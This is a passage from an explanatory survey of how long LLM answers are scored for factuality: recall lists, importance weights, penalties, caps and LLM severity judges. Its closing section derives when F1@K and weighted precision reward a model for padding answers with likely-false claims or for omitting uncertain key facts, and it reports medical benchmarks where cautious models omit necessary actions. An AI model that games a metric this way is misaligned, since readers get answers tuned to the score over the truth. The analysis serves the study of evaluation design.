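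Someone has to write the list, however. Liu and colleagues built lists for the 1,096 questions in their benchmark, FactRBench. They took 649 questions from real conversations between people and chatbots, and 447 from Reddit forums where moderators expect answers to be based on evidence. FactRBench leaves out the questions for which recall is hardest to define. The researchers removed questions with many legitimate answers, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because they considered a complete list infeasible.

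For the chatbot questions, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B to write answers. They extracted the facts, checked them with Google searches, and put every supported one on the list. For the Reddit questions, they took the facts from human answers. Each question needed at least two answers with more than 35 upvotes and at least 70 words.

The extraction method, VeriFact, is meant to make each fact complete on its own. Liu and colleagues found that SAFE had extracted the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more, but had left out the original's condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. In a sample of 451 claims extracted by SAFE, human annotators judged about 13% incomplete, and half of those lacked such a condition. VeriFact starts from SAFE's claims, asks three language models to flag incomplete claims and missing relations,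 and then has a model repair them. When people completed incomplete claims by hand, about a quarter received a different verdict, with fewer supported and more contradicted.

Liu and colleagues then measured 12 models. The table shows seven of them, including the four that helped write the lists for the chatbot questions.

| Model | Helped write the lists | Precision, all questions | Recall, chatbot questions | Recall, Reddit questions |
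|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 83.3% | 77.1% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | yes | 83.0% | 70.7% | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 80.1% | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 76.5% | 68.4% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 123B | no | 82.2% | 67.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | no | 82.8% | 62.8% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 24B | no | 80.3% | 61.5% | 17.5% |

Across all 12 models, precision and recall broadly rise together, and larger models in a family usually do better on both. The models' rankings on the two measures still differ. Qwen2.5 32B has the highest precision of the nine open models, six points above Llama 3.1 405B, but its overall recall is slightly lower, at 44.1% compared with 46.1%.

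Precision and recall can differ much more on individual answers. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked why English was not the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B replied that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official language at the federal level. Every claim was supported, so precision was 100%. But the answer gave none of the reasons on the list, such as the concern that an official language could exclude immigrants, and recall was 33.7%. That is surprisingly high for the one sentence the paper prints. If that sentence is the whole answer, many facts on the list must overlap.

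Recall depends heavily on whose answers supplied the list of facts. Liu and colleagues warn that it may be inflated for the four models whose answers were used. These models take the first four places on the chatbot questions, but come first, fifth, seventh and ninth on the Reddit questions, where people wrote the source answers. The change in order fits the warning, though it doesn't measure the inflation exactly because the questions differ too. Recall is also much lower for every model on the Reddit questions, at between 13% and 18%. Liu and colleagues suggest that human answers are more diverse than those of language models. GPT-4o thus appears to cover about three quarters of what an answer should contain on the chatbot questions, but about a sixth on the Reddit questions.

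### Lists made from retrieved documents

Jafari and colleagues build their lists from documents, so no model's answer supplies the facts. Their method has several steps.

For each question, the researchers retrieve documents from a source such as Wikipedia or Google Search. A language model then extracts short factual statements from each passage. The researchers pool these statements, group those with nearly the same meaning, and keep one from each group.

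Next, a language model rates every fact from 1 to 5 for *relevance*, meaning how directly it helps to answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for *salience*, meaning how central it is to the topic. The researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1, so that a rating of *r* becomes (*r* − 1)/4. The importance of fact *f* is a weighted sum of the rescaled relevance *r̃* and salience *s̃*:

imp(*f*) = *αr̃* + *βs̃*

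They set *α* and *β* to 1 when combining the two ratings, then rank the facts by importance. The list can end after a fixed number of facts or below a chosen level of importance. The two ratings may overlap a good deal, because the language model's instructions describe salience as importance for answering the question, which is close to the definition of relevance.

Finally, a language model judges whether the answer covers each fact on the list. Ordinary recall is the share of those facts that the answer covers. *Weighted recall* divides the total importance of the covered facts by the total importance of the list. Suppose the chemist's list has only three facts, with the following ratings.

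| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The element she discovered | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Her university | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Her childhood street | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

A biography that covers the university and the street but not the element has an ordinary recall of 2/3, or 0.67. Its weighted recall is 1.50/3.50, or 0.43.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 biographies, 200 prompts from LongFact, and 200 from LongForm, whose prompts a language model generated from existing documents. None of the six is among today's leading models. The results below use ordinary recall, and each cell gives recall, precision and F1 in percent.

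| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 / 8.0 / 4.0 | 30.3 / 35.9 / 28.2 | 5.3 / 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.9 / 14.0 / 8.3 | 31.8 / 34.4 / 27.4 | 8.5 / 27.7 / 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0 / 6.3 / 3.0 | 34.7 / 36.5 / 30.7 | 4.4 / 20.1 / 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 / 9.9 / 4.8 | 37.9 / 35.5 / 32.2 | 6.2 / 20.7 / 6.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.1 / 13.3 / 8.2 | 42.6 / 38.6 / 36.8 | 7.2 / 33.4 / 8.6 |
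| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 / 14.1 / 9.4 | 44.4 / 28.6 / 30.4 | 8.3 / 24.5 / 8.2 |

Some average F1 scores are lower than both average precision and average recall. The harmonic mean of two numbers can't be lower than both, but these averages can be, because the researchers calculate F1 for each answer and then average. The paper's text also gives GPT-4o mini's F1 on LongFact as 44.4%, but the table lists it as 36.8%, and 44.4% is Gemini's recall.

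Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. The table supports this for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models have higher recall than precision.

The precision of the biographies is low, between 6% and 14%, mainly because of the evidence used to check them. Jafari and colleagues check every claim against the documents they retrieved for the original request, rather than searching for each claim separately as VeriScore does, so a true claim counts as unsupported if those documents don't mention it. The lists for biographies average only 11.4 facts, which suggests that the documents often supplied little material. Chen and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B for biographies of 183 people from the FActScore data. With a web search for each claim, they measured a precision of 25.9%, compared with Jafari and colleagues' 8.0%.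 The biographies did contain some real errors, such as wrong birth years, and Jafari and colleagues found direct contradictions most often in this dataset. But the largest group of claims in every dataset was neither supported nor contradicted, so these precision figures are a poor guide to how many claims were false.

A sensible biography can score low on recall. Llama 3.1 8B's recall was 5% on lists averaging 11.4 facts, so its average biography covered less than one of them. Under the extraction instructions, the facts should be specific, unique statements that offer new insights or something unusual, and a sensible biography can easily leave such details out. The statements can also be long, as in the instructions' example that Adam Brody's breakout role was as Seth Cohen in the Fox series *The O.C.*, which ran from 2003 to 2007. The judge must accept a fact only if the answer states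 or clearly implies it, so a biography that mentions the role but not the years could get no credit.

The comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o mini on LongFact is more informative, since both are scored with the same lists and documents. Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher and its precision was ten points lower, so length alone is an inefficient way to cover a list.

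The researchers did not publish results for weighted recall. Instead, they used the importance ratings to shorten the lists of facts, and compared recall on the most important fact, the top five, and the full list. Models covered a few highly important facts more reliably than the full set. For the top fact, ranking by relevance alone often gave lower recall than ranking by both relevance and salience, while ranking by salience alone gave about the same recall or slightly higher. Relevance mattered more on longer lists. This suggests that models tend to include the best-known fact about a subject but less reliably include the further details a particular question calls for.

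### What each method can miss

Recall measured against a target number of facts may not reflect the absence of any particular fact, however important, but it does give credit for correct facts that nobody anticipated. Suppose the chemist also published a novel under a pseudonym, and the biography mentions it. Under F1@K, this claim counts like any other if the checker finds evidence for it. With a reference list, it adds nothing to recall unless whoever wrote the list also knew about the novel. In FactRBench, the claim can still raise precision if the stored web pages mention the novel. In Jafari and colleagues' method, the same documents supply both the list and the evidence, so if they don't mention the novel, the claim adds nothing to recall and lowers precision.

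Liu and colleagues note that recall can be too low when the reference list is missing facts, but it can also be too high. Suppose an answer covers eight of ten listed facts, for a recall of 0.80, and the list lacks five other facts that belong on it. The answer's true recall is 13/15, or 0.87, if it contains all five, and 8/15, or 0.53, if it contains none. Overestimated recall is a particular risk when language models write the list, because the model under test may have the same gaps in its knowledge.

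Errors on the list also make recall less accurate. Jafari and colleagues mention that retrieved sources can be noisy or contradict each other, and their coverage judge must treat every listed fact as true. If a web page names the wrong university and this error gets onto the list, a biography that names the right one loses recall.

A list of facts also doesn't show how much each one should count. In a plain list of 70 facts, each is worth a seventieth of the recall, however important it is, unless whoever writes the list adds weights or labels such as "vital" and "okay".

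The purpose of the score also matters. Li and colleagues use lists in training, as others use rubrics. They build each list from the model's own knowledge by sampling eight answers to the question from the original model, checking the claims against Wikipedia, and keeping the supported ones after removing duplicates and unimportant items. Recall on such a list measures how much of what the model can already state correctly appears in a given answer. If none of the eight answers correctly names the chemist's element, the element will not be on the list, and an answer can get full recall without mentioning it.

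## Weighing one critical error against many trivial ones

Suppose a user asks how many planets the solar system has. The answer says nine, but everything else in it is right, including the order of the planets and which of them have rings. If it makes 20 claims, its claim precision is 95%. Another 20-claim answer whose only error is the diameter of Neptune also scores 95%, even though it gets the number of planets right. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses the planet question to show that both precision and recall can stay high when a long answer misstates or omits the key fact.

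The obvious remedy is to give some claims or errors more weight than others, based on at least three different things. *Importance* is how much a claim matters to the question. The chemist's element is important and her childhood street is not, whether or not the biography gets them right. *Severity* is how badly an error misleads. If she was born in 1890, 1790 is a worse error than 1891, though the two false claims are equally important. *Harm* depends on what a reader does with the information. A passing remark that the element's salts are safe to handle without gloves has little to do with who discovered it, but a reader who believed it could be injured. The three often go together, so it is easy to measure one and report it as another.

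### Scoring only the vital claims

Wanner and colleagues collected 6,733 queries from six datasets to find out how much existing scores change when the key fact is wrong or missing. Of these queries, 3,000 have a single correct answer, as trivia questions do, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o wrote a one-paragraph answer to each query, then made two edited copies, one that omits the information most important to the query and one that falsifies it. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the falsified copy says Sioux instead of Apache. The edits are minimal, so the same sentence still places him among the Chiricahua Apache.

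The researchers' own measures, VITAL, start from the usual list of claims. GPT-4o ranks the claims by importance to the query, regardless of whether they are true, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. *Vital precision* is the share of vital claims that the source documents support. For recall, GPT-4o also lists facts from the documents and labels each one vital or okay. *Vital recall* is the share of vital facts that the answer covers. The results for single-answer queries were as follows.

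| Measure | Normal answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by six points and vital precision by 24. Most of the difference comes from vital precision's smaller denominator. These answers contain about 22 claims on average, of which only four or five are vital, so one false claim is a much larger share of the vital claims than of all claims. For open-ended queries, GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims vital, and vital precision's advantage nearly disappeared, with a drop of seven points compared with five for FActScore.

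Removing the key fact does not lower either kind of precision, because both count only the claims an answer makes. Only the recall measures fall, and vital recall falls the most, from 52% to 27%.

Wanner and colleagues also propose a test that flags a whole answer if any vital claim is unsupported. It flags nearly 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the normal ones. In a collection with equal numbers of each, a third of the flagged answers would be normal. Some of those flags are probably correct, since the normal answers are ordinary GPT-4o output and may contain real errors about vital facts. Still, the test cannot distinguish a newly planted error from faults that were already there. It also flags slightly fewer answers when the key fact has been removed. In one such case GPT-4o found no vital claims, and an answer without any passes automatically.

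A companion test flags answers that miss any vital fact on the list. It works moderately well for single-answer queries, but for open-ended ones it flags 87% of normal answers and 91% of answers with the key fact removed. The lists for open-ended queries contain almost ten vital facts on average, so an answer can easily miss one. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography.

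In this experiment, GPT-4o wrote the answers, chose which fact to falsify, and labeled which claims were vital, so its labels had a good chance of covering the facts it had edited. Human readers' labels might match the edits less well.

### Weights from agreement

Wanner and colleagues trace the labels "vital" and "okay" to Ellen Voorhees's overview of the 2003 question-answering track at TREC, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Voorhees called a minimal piece of useful information a *nugget*, and each nugget received one of the two labels. In 2006, Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman showed how to turn the labels into finer grades by combining several assessors' judgements, so that a nugget counts for more when more assessors consider it important.

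Weights can also come from agreement among reference texts, without anyone rating importance directly. In the *pyramid method*, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004 for evaluating summaries, a piece of content gets more weight the more reference summaries contain it. The few widely shared pieces form the top of the pyramid, and the many that appear in only one summary form the base.

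Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, adapt the pyramid to long answers by language models. They ask three strong models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus) the same question, split the three answers into claims, and merge claims that mean the same thing. A claim made by all three models gets a weight of 4, a claim made by two gets 3, and a claim made by one gets 2. The weights then replace the simple counts in precision:

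*P*w = (total weight of supported claims) / (total weight of all claims in the answer)

Weighted recall is the weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of the merged list. Because that list may contain redundant material, the researchers also use a version that gives full recall once the supported claims reach 80% of the total weight. Weighted F1 is the harmonic mean of weighted precision and weighted recall.

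A motivating example is a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but says their population exceeds 18 million, when it exceeds 19 million. Another incorrectly names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer contains one false claim out of four, so both have a precision of 75%.

It is unclear whether the pyramid solves this problem. Probably none of the three reference models said that the Han are the largest minority, so the claim would not be in the pyramid, and the formulas do not specify what weight it should get. If claims outside the pyramid get a low weight, the worst error in the example would be one of those that lower the score least. The pyramid also measures how commonly models mention something, which is only a rough guide to what the user wanted to know. For example, all three models would surely mention that the chemist was a chemist,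 so that claim would get the highest weight. A mistake that all three shared would get the same weight, because the researchers do not check the pyramid for errors.

Ning and colleagues asked two people to rate the models' answers to 50 questions and found a correlation of 0.70 between these ratings and the weighted F1. The reported *p*-value of 0.036 fits a comparison of nine averages, one for each model. With so few points, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers don't report the correlation for an unweighted F1, so the result doesn't show that the weights helped. Weights also don't make precision sensitive to omissions. On the LongFact questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest weighted precision of the nine models (0.91) but the lowest weighted F1 (0.46), because it covered so little of the list.

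A false claim can be sensibly weighted by the importance of the fact it contradicts. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits a reference answer into scoring points worth 3 for critical, 2 for moderate and 1 for minor content. An answer earns full, half or no credit for each point. A separate penalty equals the weight of the points the answer contradicts divided by the total weight of all points. Here, the wrong element contradicts the point about the right element and so carries that point's full weight. The method needs a reference answer, and it cannot penalize a false statement about something not covered by the reference. The weights that Jafari and colleagues built from relevance and salience have the same limitation, since they belong to facts on a list.

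Yu and colleagues compared their scores with quality rankings of answers from ten models. Weighted coverage matched the rankings better than the contradiction penalty did on seven of ten datasets. But GPT-4o produced those rankings, so the result may show only that GPT-4o prefers complete answers.

### Penalty points, caps and counts of major errors

People who evaluate translations often score the errors and give no credit for individual correct statements. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), an annotator marks each error with a type and a severity, and the score depends on the weighted total. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to mark the errors. The model checks each translation separately for fluency, accuracy and consistency, and rates every error from 1, a slight change in wording that leaves the message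 clear, to 4, a substantial distortion. The score is minus the sum of the ratings, so a passage with errors rated 2, 1 and 3 scores −6, and one with no errors scores 0.

Correct text earns no points in this system, so it never offsets an error. Small errors can still add up to a large one, since four errors rated 1 lose as many points as one rated 4. Longer texts also tend to lose more points because they have more room for errors. If the system counted only false statements, an empty text would get a perfect score. The scheme of Kim and colleagues avoids this because the evaluator has the original text and can mark whatever the translation leaves out, but an evaluator scoring an answer to a question about a chemist has no such original.

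Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParseBench-2*, use a different design for document parsing, the task of turning a page image into text and tables. They compute a content score *m*, which measures how much of the page the software recovered, and a severity cap *c*, which is 1 minus the penalties for all detected errors and never goes below zero. The final score is the lower of the two:

*S* = min(*m*, *c*)

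The score cannot rise above the cap, however much correct material the output contains. The researchers wrote a policy and then tuned their scoring code to follow it. A critical error, such as changing $4,200 to $4,700 on a form, must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least ten points out of 100, regardless of the page's length. A major error must lower it by at least five points, and a harmless change of format must not lower it at all. On one page, a parser invented an entire table of percentages. That output scored 98.6 on an earlier metric, the same as a correct one, and 58.7 on the new metric.

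For tables, the content score alone reached 50.0 out of 100 for agreement with the policy, and adding the cap raised this to 87.8. The researchers had tuned the metrics on the same test cases, and the policy expresses their own judgement, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose parser ranks first on the benchmark. The idea of a cap doesn't depend on that ranking, but choosing sensible penalties for long answers to open questions would require separate evidence.

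The simplest way to stop correct claims from hiding a serious error is to report the share of answers with at least one major error, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. According to the news site Aigazine, the GPT-5.2 system card also gives this figure, which fell to 5.8% from 8.8% for GPT-5.1. The share of incorrect claims fell proportionally more, from 1.5% to 0.8%. The hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card gives no separate figure for major errors. Its count of repeated user-flagged errors leaves part of the weighting to users, who presumably flag the errors they notice and care about.

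### Four biographies under five rules

Applying these rules to the same four texts makes their differences clearer. The original biography of the chemist has 30 claims, including one that names the wrong element and five with small errors. A second version names the right element but has ten small errors. A third is the original without the claim about the element. A fourth is the original with 30 true but trivial claims added.

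The weights here are invented. Weighted precision gives the claim about the element a weight of 4 and every other claim a weight of 1. The penalty is also 4 points for the wrong element and 1 point for each small error. The capped score is the lower of claim precision and a cap that drops by 0.50 for the wrong element and by 0.02 for each small error.

| Biography | Claim precision | Weighted precision | Penalty points | Capped score | Major error? |
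|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.73 | −9 | 0.40 | yes |
| Right element, ten small errors | 0.67 | 0.70 | −10 | 0.67 | no |
| Element deleted | 0.83 | 0.83 | −5 | 0.83 | no |
| Original with padding | 0.90 | 0.86 | −9 | 0.40 | yes |

Claim precision, weighted precision and penalty points all place the original above the version that names the right element. The cap and the major-error count reverse this order. A larger weight would reverse it for weighted precision as well. If the claim about the element has weight *w*, the original scores 24/(29 + *w*), and a 30-claim biography with the right element and *e* small errors scores (29 − *e* + *w*)/(29 + *w*). The second score is higher only when

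*w* > *e* − 5

With ten small errors, the element must therefore weigh more than 5. Whoever picks the weights for any weighted average decides how many wrong street names equal one wrong element. Penalty points and the capped score also set such a number, although under the capped score the version with the right element would need 18 small errors before it fell to the original's 0.40. A count of major errors sets no such number because it ignores small errors, so a biography with the right element and 29 small errors would pass.

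Padding raises both kinds of precision but leaves the other three results unchanged. The cap, however, has no effect when an answer's content score is already well below it. A further serious error then lowers the score only by the small amount it takes off the content score. A cap therefore protects readers best from serious errors in answers that are mostly good.

Deleting the claim about the element improves the original's score under all five rules, most of all under the cap, where the score more than doubles. A heavier penalty for a wrong element increases the gain from deleting it, unless the rule also penalizes the omission. If the rule also deducted four points for a missing element, the shortened biography would score −9, the same as the original. Whether an omission should lose as many points as a false statement depends on what the reader needs the answer for.

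### Omissions in medical advice

Medicine is a useful test case because experts can often say what a good answer must include. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a primary care physician asked a specialist for advice. Each case has a menu of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, with 4,249 actions across all cases. Specialists rated whether each action's benefit outweighs its harm, and how serious the harm would be. The same scale covers recommending a harmful action and failing to recommend a necessary one. The study rates recommended actions instead of factual claims, but it makes the comparison needed in the biography example.

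Across the 31 models tested, omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. Part of this imbalance comes from the menus, because a program that chose actions at random would have made 63.9% of its severe errors by omission. The models' share was still almost 13 percentage points higher. Single models and teams of models that recommended fewer actions of uncertain value also tended to miss more necessary actions. Overall safety was highest at a moderate level of caution.

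In the same data, the ranking of models depends on whether we count severe errors or the cases that contain them. A dummy model that only ever offered reassurance made 29 severe errors in the 100 cases, while the two worst real models made about 40 each. But every real model made a severe error in at most 22% of cases, compared with 29% for the dummy, so the worst models must have made more than one severe error in some cases. Someone who cares about the total burden of harm would rank the dummy above those two models, while someone who cares about how many patients are exposed to harm would rank it below them.

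*IatroBench* (2026) also scores the two kinds of harm separately. Across six models, mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, and mean harm from wrong or dangerous advice ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. GPT-5.2 had the lowest harm from wrong or dangerous advice but the second-highest omission harm (1.13), after Llama 4 Maverick.

That second place depends on how the benchmark treats missing answers. GPT-5.2's 125 scores include 18 empty outputs, each counted as an omission harm of 4, although the preregistered plan excluded empty outputs. Without them, GPT-5.2's mean would be about 0.65, the lowest of the six. The ranking also calls for caution because one of Anthropic's Opus models did the scoring, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the best published omission score. Because the benchmark focuses on omission, its scenarios may also produce more omissions than ordinary medical questions would.

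Neither study implies that omissions are generally worse than false statements. In these cases, an omission may leave a patient without a test or treatment that experts agree on. But leaving the honorary degree out of the chemist's biography harms nobody, and most readers would prefer that omission to a wrong date.

### Who judges severity, and how well

Wu and colleagues take their weights from a panel of physicians, Doulcet and colleagues from their own policy, and Ning and colleagues from agreement among models. Wanner and colleagues leave the size of the weights open, suggesting that it should follow users' preferences and may vary with the topic. In an appendix, they try weights that decline steadily down GPT-4o's ranking, but they consider this unrealistic in most cases because it assumes that each claim is strictly more important than the next.

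The cheapest way to weigh errors would be to ask a language model how bad each one is. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) collected answers from 21 open-weight models to 10,000 factual queries and had language models rate each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication) in steps of 0.5. Two such judges had an intraclass correlation of only 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Three human experts who rated a sample of 519 answers reached 0.66. In manual checks, 33.5% of the language models' ratings of 2.0 were too harsh, compared with 13.7% of the human ones.

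Averaging ratings improves reliability for both kinds of judge. The mean of two language models' ratings had a reliability of 0.55, and the mean of the three experts' ratings 0.85. Errors in single ratings also partly cancel when comparing whole models. Across 15 models, severity rankings from human and automatic ratings correlated at 0.89. Automatic severity ratings may therefore be usable for comparing models over thousands of answers, but still unreliable for deciding which of two answers is worse.

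Wang also wanted to know whether models with the same error rate differ in how bad their errors are. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made an error on 58.6% of the queries. The study borrows a formula from seismology that relates the size of earthquakes to how often they occur:

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*

Here *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, and a small *b* means that severe errors are relatively common. The estimates of *b* for the upper part of the scale were 0.655 for DeepSeek and 1.122 for Ministral, so with each additional point of severity, errors became about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Neither an error rate nor the share of answers with any error shows this difference.

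The exact rankings are fragile, though. With a five-level scale instead of the original nine, the ranking of models by *b* correlated at only 0.16 with the original ranking. The number of model pairs with similar error rates but clearly different values of *b* ranged from 7 to 58 out of 210, depending on how Wang combined the two automatic ratings. A planned test of whether mild errors on easy questions predict the number of severe errors on hard ones also failed. The results are better evidence that equal error rates can hide unequal severity than they are for any particular ranking by *b*.

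Models can also disagree with people systematically, and averaging does not remove that kind of error. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 university students to rate the quality of short picture descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description had one mistake about a person's age, gender, clothing type or clothing colour. On average, the students rated descriptions with a colour error 16 points lower than those with an age error. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models treated colour errors as no worse than age errors, and a fourth model, Doubao, rated them only seven points worse.

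The human ratings also varied. The students considered gender errors the most serious, whereas participants in an earlier experiment with a similar design had put colour first. The students also judged colour errors more harshly when they saw the picture than when they saw only a correct description in words. Sun and colleagues used very few pictures, and getting a shirt's colour wrong is very different from getting a chemical element wrong. Still, if people's judgements of severity change with what they are shown, one set of weights is unlikely to suit every reader.

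A judge that compares two flawed outputs directly can also misjudge which error is worse. Doulcet and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two parsed versions of it, and asked which version was better. The model usually preferred a correct version to a faulty one. When both contained errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. It also often preferred one version to another when they differed only in a harmless formatting detail. The researchers used a published prompt and one judgement per comparison, so a better prompt or a stronger model might do better.

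Their benchmark also stores the detected errors separately from the penalties. Anyone who disagrees with the weights, for example because they consider a missing field worse than a wrong digit, can change the penalties and recompute every score without running the parsers again. Evaluators of long answers could do the same by publishing the claims, verdicts and severity labels along with the total.

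## When each scoring rule rewards adding a doubtful claim

A model writing a long answer could often add another claim that may not be supported. Suppose the answer already has T claims, the expected number of supported claims is S by the model's estimates, and the additional claim has probability *p* of being supported. Each scoring rule has a *break-even confidence*, the value of *p* above which adding the claim raises the expected score. For the chemist's biography, assume that T = 30 and S = 24.

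The derivations assume that the model's estimate of *p* is correct, that its claims are independent of each other, and that training finds the answer with the highest expected score. All three assumptions are doubtful, for reasons given after the algebra.

### Claim precision

The new claim adds *p* to the expected number of supported claims and 1 to the total. Expected precision rises if

(S + *p*)/(T + 1) > S/T

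Multiplying both sides by T(T + 1) gives

ST + *p*T > ST + S

Subtracting ST and dividing by T leaves

*p* > S/T

Adding a claim therefore raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. In the biography, it needs a probability above 0.80. A claim with a probability of 0.75 is probably true, but adding it lowers expected precision to 24.75/31, or 0.798.

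The same inequality implies that expected precision is highest when an answer contains only the model's safest claim, even if that claim tells the reader little. Suppose the model's five safest claims have probabilities of being true of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. An answer with only the first has an expected precision of 0.99. Adding the others one at a time lowers it to 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.92.

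### F1@K

As long as S is no higher than the target K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K). Adding the claim raises it if

2(S + *p*)/(T + K + 1) > 2S/(T + K)

Dividing by 2 and multiplying out the denominators gives

S(T + K) + *p*(T + K) > S(T + K) + S

so that

*p* > S/(T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current F1@K. For the biography with K = 64, it is 24/94, or about 0.26, so the rule rewards claims that are much more likely to be false than true. Suppose the model adds 20 claims, each with a 0.40 probability of being supported. On average, eight will be supported and 12 will not. Expected precision falls from 0.80 to 0.64 and the expected number of unsupported claims triples from six to 18, but F1@64 rises from 0.51 to 0.56.

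The threshold is a known property of F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) studies programs that assign labels, such as subject headings for medical articles. Ordinary F1 has the same form, where T is the number of labels assigned and K is the number that apply. The paper proves that a program with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by assigning every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

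Lipton and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the rest of the batch. A label with a probability of 0.1 is worth assigning if it is the most probable one available, but not if there are many others at 0.5, which raise the threshold to about 1/3. The same applies to long answers, where F1@K rewards weaker models for adding more doubtful claims. If the model expected only six of its 30 claims to be supported, its threshold at K = 64 would be 6/94, or 0.06.

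The other consequence is that a program that gives every label the same probability maximizes F1 by assigning all of them. Under F1@K, a model whose claims all have probability *p* of being supported has S = *p*T, so its threshold is *p*T/(T + K), which is always below *p*. Each further claim therefore raises its score until it reaches K supported ones. With *p* = 0.1 and K = 64, that takes about 640 claims, 576 of them unsupported, and the score is 0.18, compared with 0.03 for ten claims.

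Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change the score. For the biography with K = 20, F1@K is 48/54, or 0.889. Adding a supported claim raises it to 50/56 (0.893), and adding an unsupported one lowers it to 48/55 (0.873). The loss is about four times the gain, so the break-even confidence is 0.803, close to the 0.80 for precision. The threshold changes abruptly at K. With K = 25, one more than the biography's 24 supported claims, it would be 24/55, or 0.44. The change would be more gradual if the number of supported claims were uncertain when the model answered.

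### One point per supported claim, a penalty for the rest

Another rule gives one point for each supported claim and takes away L points for each unsupported one. The new claim changes the expected total by

*p* − L(1 − *p*) = (1 + L)*p* − L

which is positive if

*p* > L/(1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give thresholds of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. Neither S nor T appears in the formula, so whether a claim is worth adding doesn't depend on how good the answer already is. At L = 1, the 20 claims with a probability of 0.40 that raised F1@64 would lower the expected score by four points.

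Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trace this threshold to Chow (1970). Exams have used such penalties too, including India's JEE and NEET and earlier versions of the American SAT, according to OpenAI's paper on why models hallucinate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that a penalty of L creates the same incentive as giving an abstention partial credit of L/(1 + L). They propose stating the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it as a student would.

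Their proposal concerns questions with one answer, and a long answer raises the further issue of whether to add or average the points. The biography's total is 24 − 6L, which is 18 at L = 1 and −30 at L = 9, where an empty answer would do better. If an evaluator divides the total by T to make long and short answers comparable, the score becomes

(S − L(T − S))/T = (1 + L)S/T − L

This is claim precision on a different scale, so the threshold is again S/T and the best answer is the single safest claim. Keeping the total avoids that, but then every claim above the threshold raises the score, including trivial ones that are almost certain to be true.

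### Importance weights

Let W be the total weight of the claims in an answer and V the expected weight of the supported ones, so that weighted precision is V/W. A new claim with weight *w* raises it if

(V + *pw*)/(W + *w*) > V/W

Multiplying out gives

VW + *pw*W > VW + V*w*

and therefore

*p* > V/W

The threshold is the current weighted precision. The new claim's own weight has dropped out, although it still determines how much the score changes:

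*w*(*p* − V/W)/(W + *w*)

Suppose the model has written everything in the biography except the chemist's element. It estimates that 24 of those 29 claims, each with weight 1, will be supported, so the expected weighted precision is 0.828. It gives its claim about the element a 70% chance of being supported. If that claim has weight 1, including it lowers the expected score by 0.4 points out of 100. If it has weight 4, the loss is 1.5 points. The higher weight was meant to encourage accuracy about the element, but it increases the incentive to leave the element out when the model is uncertain.

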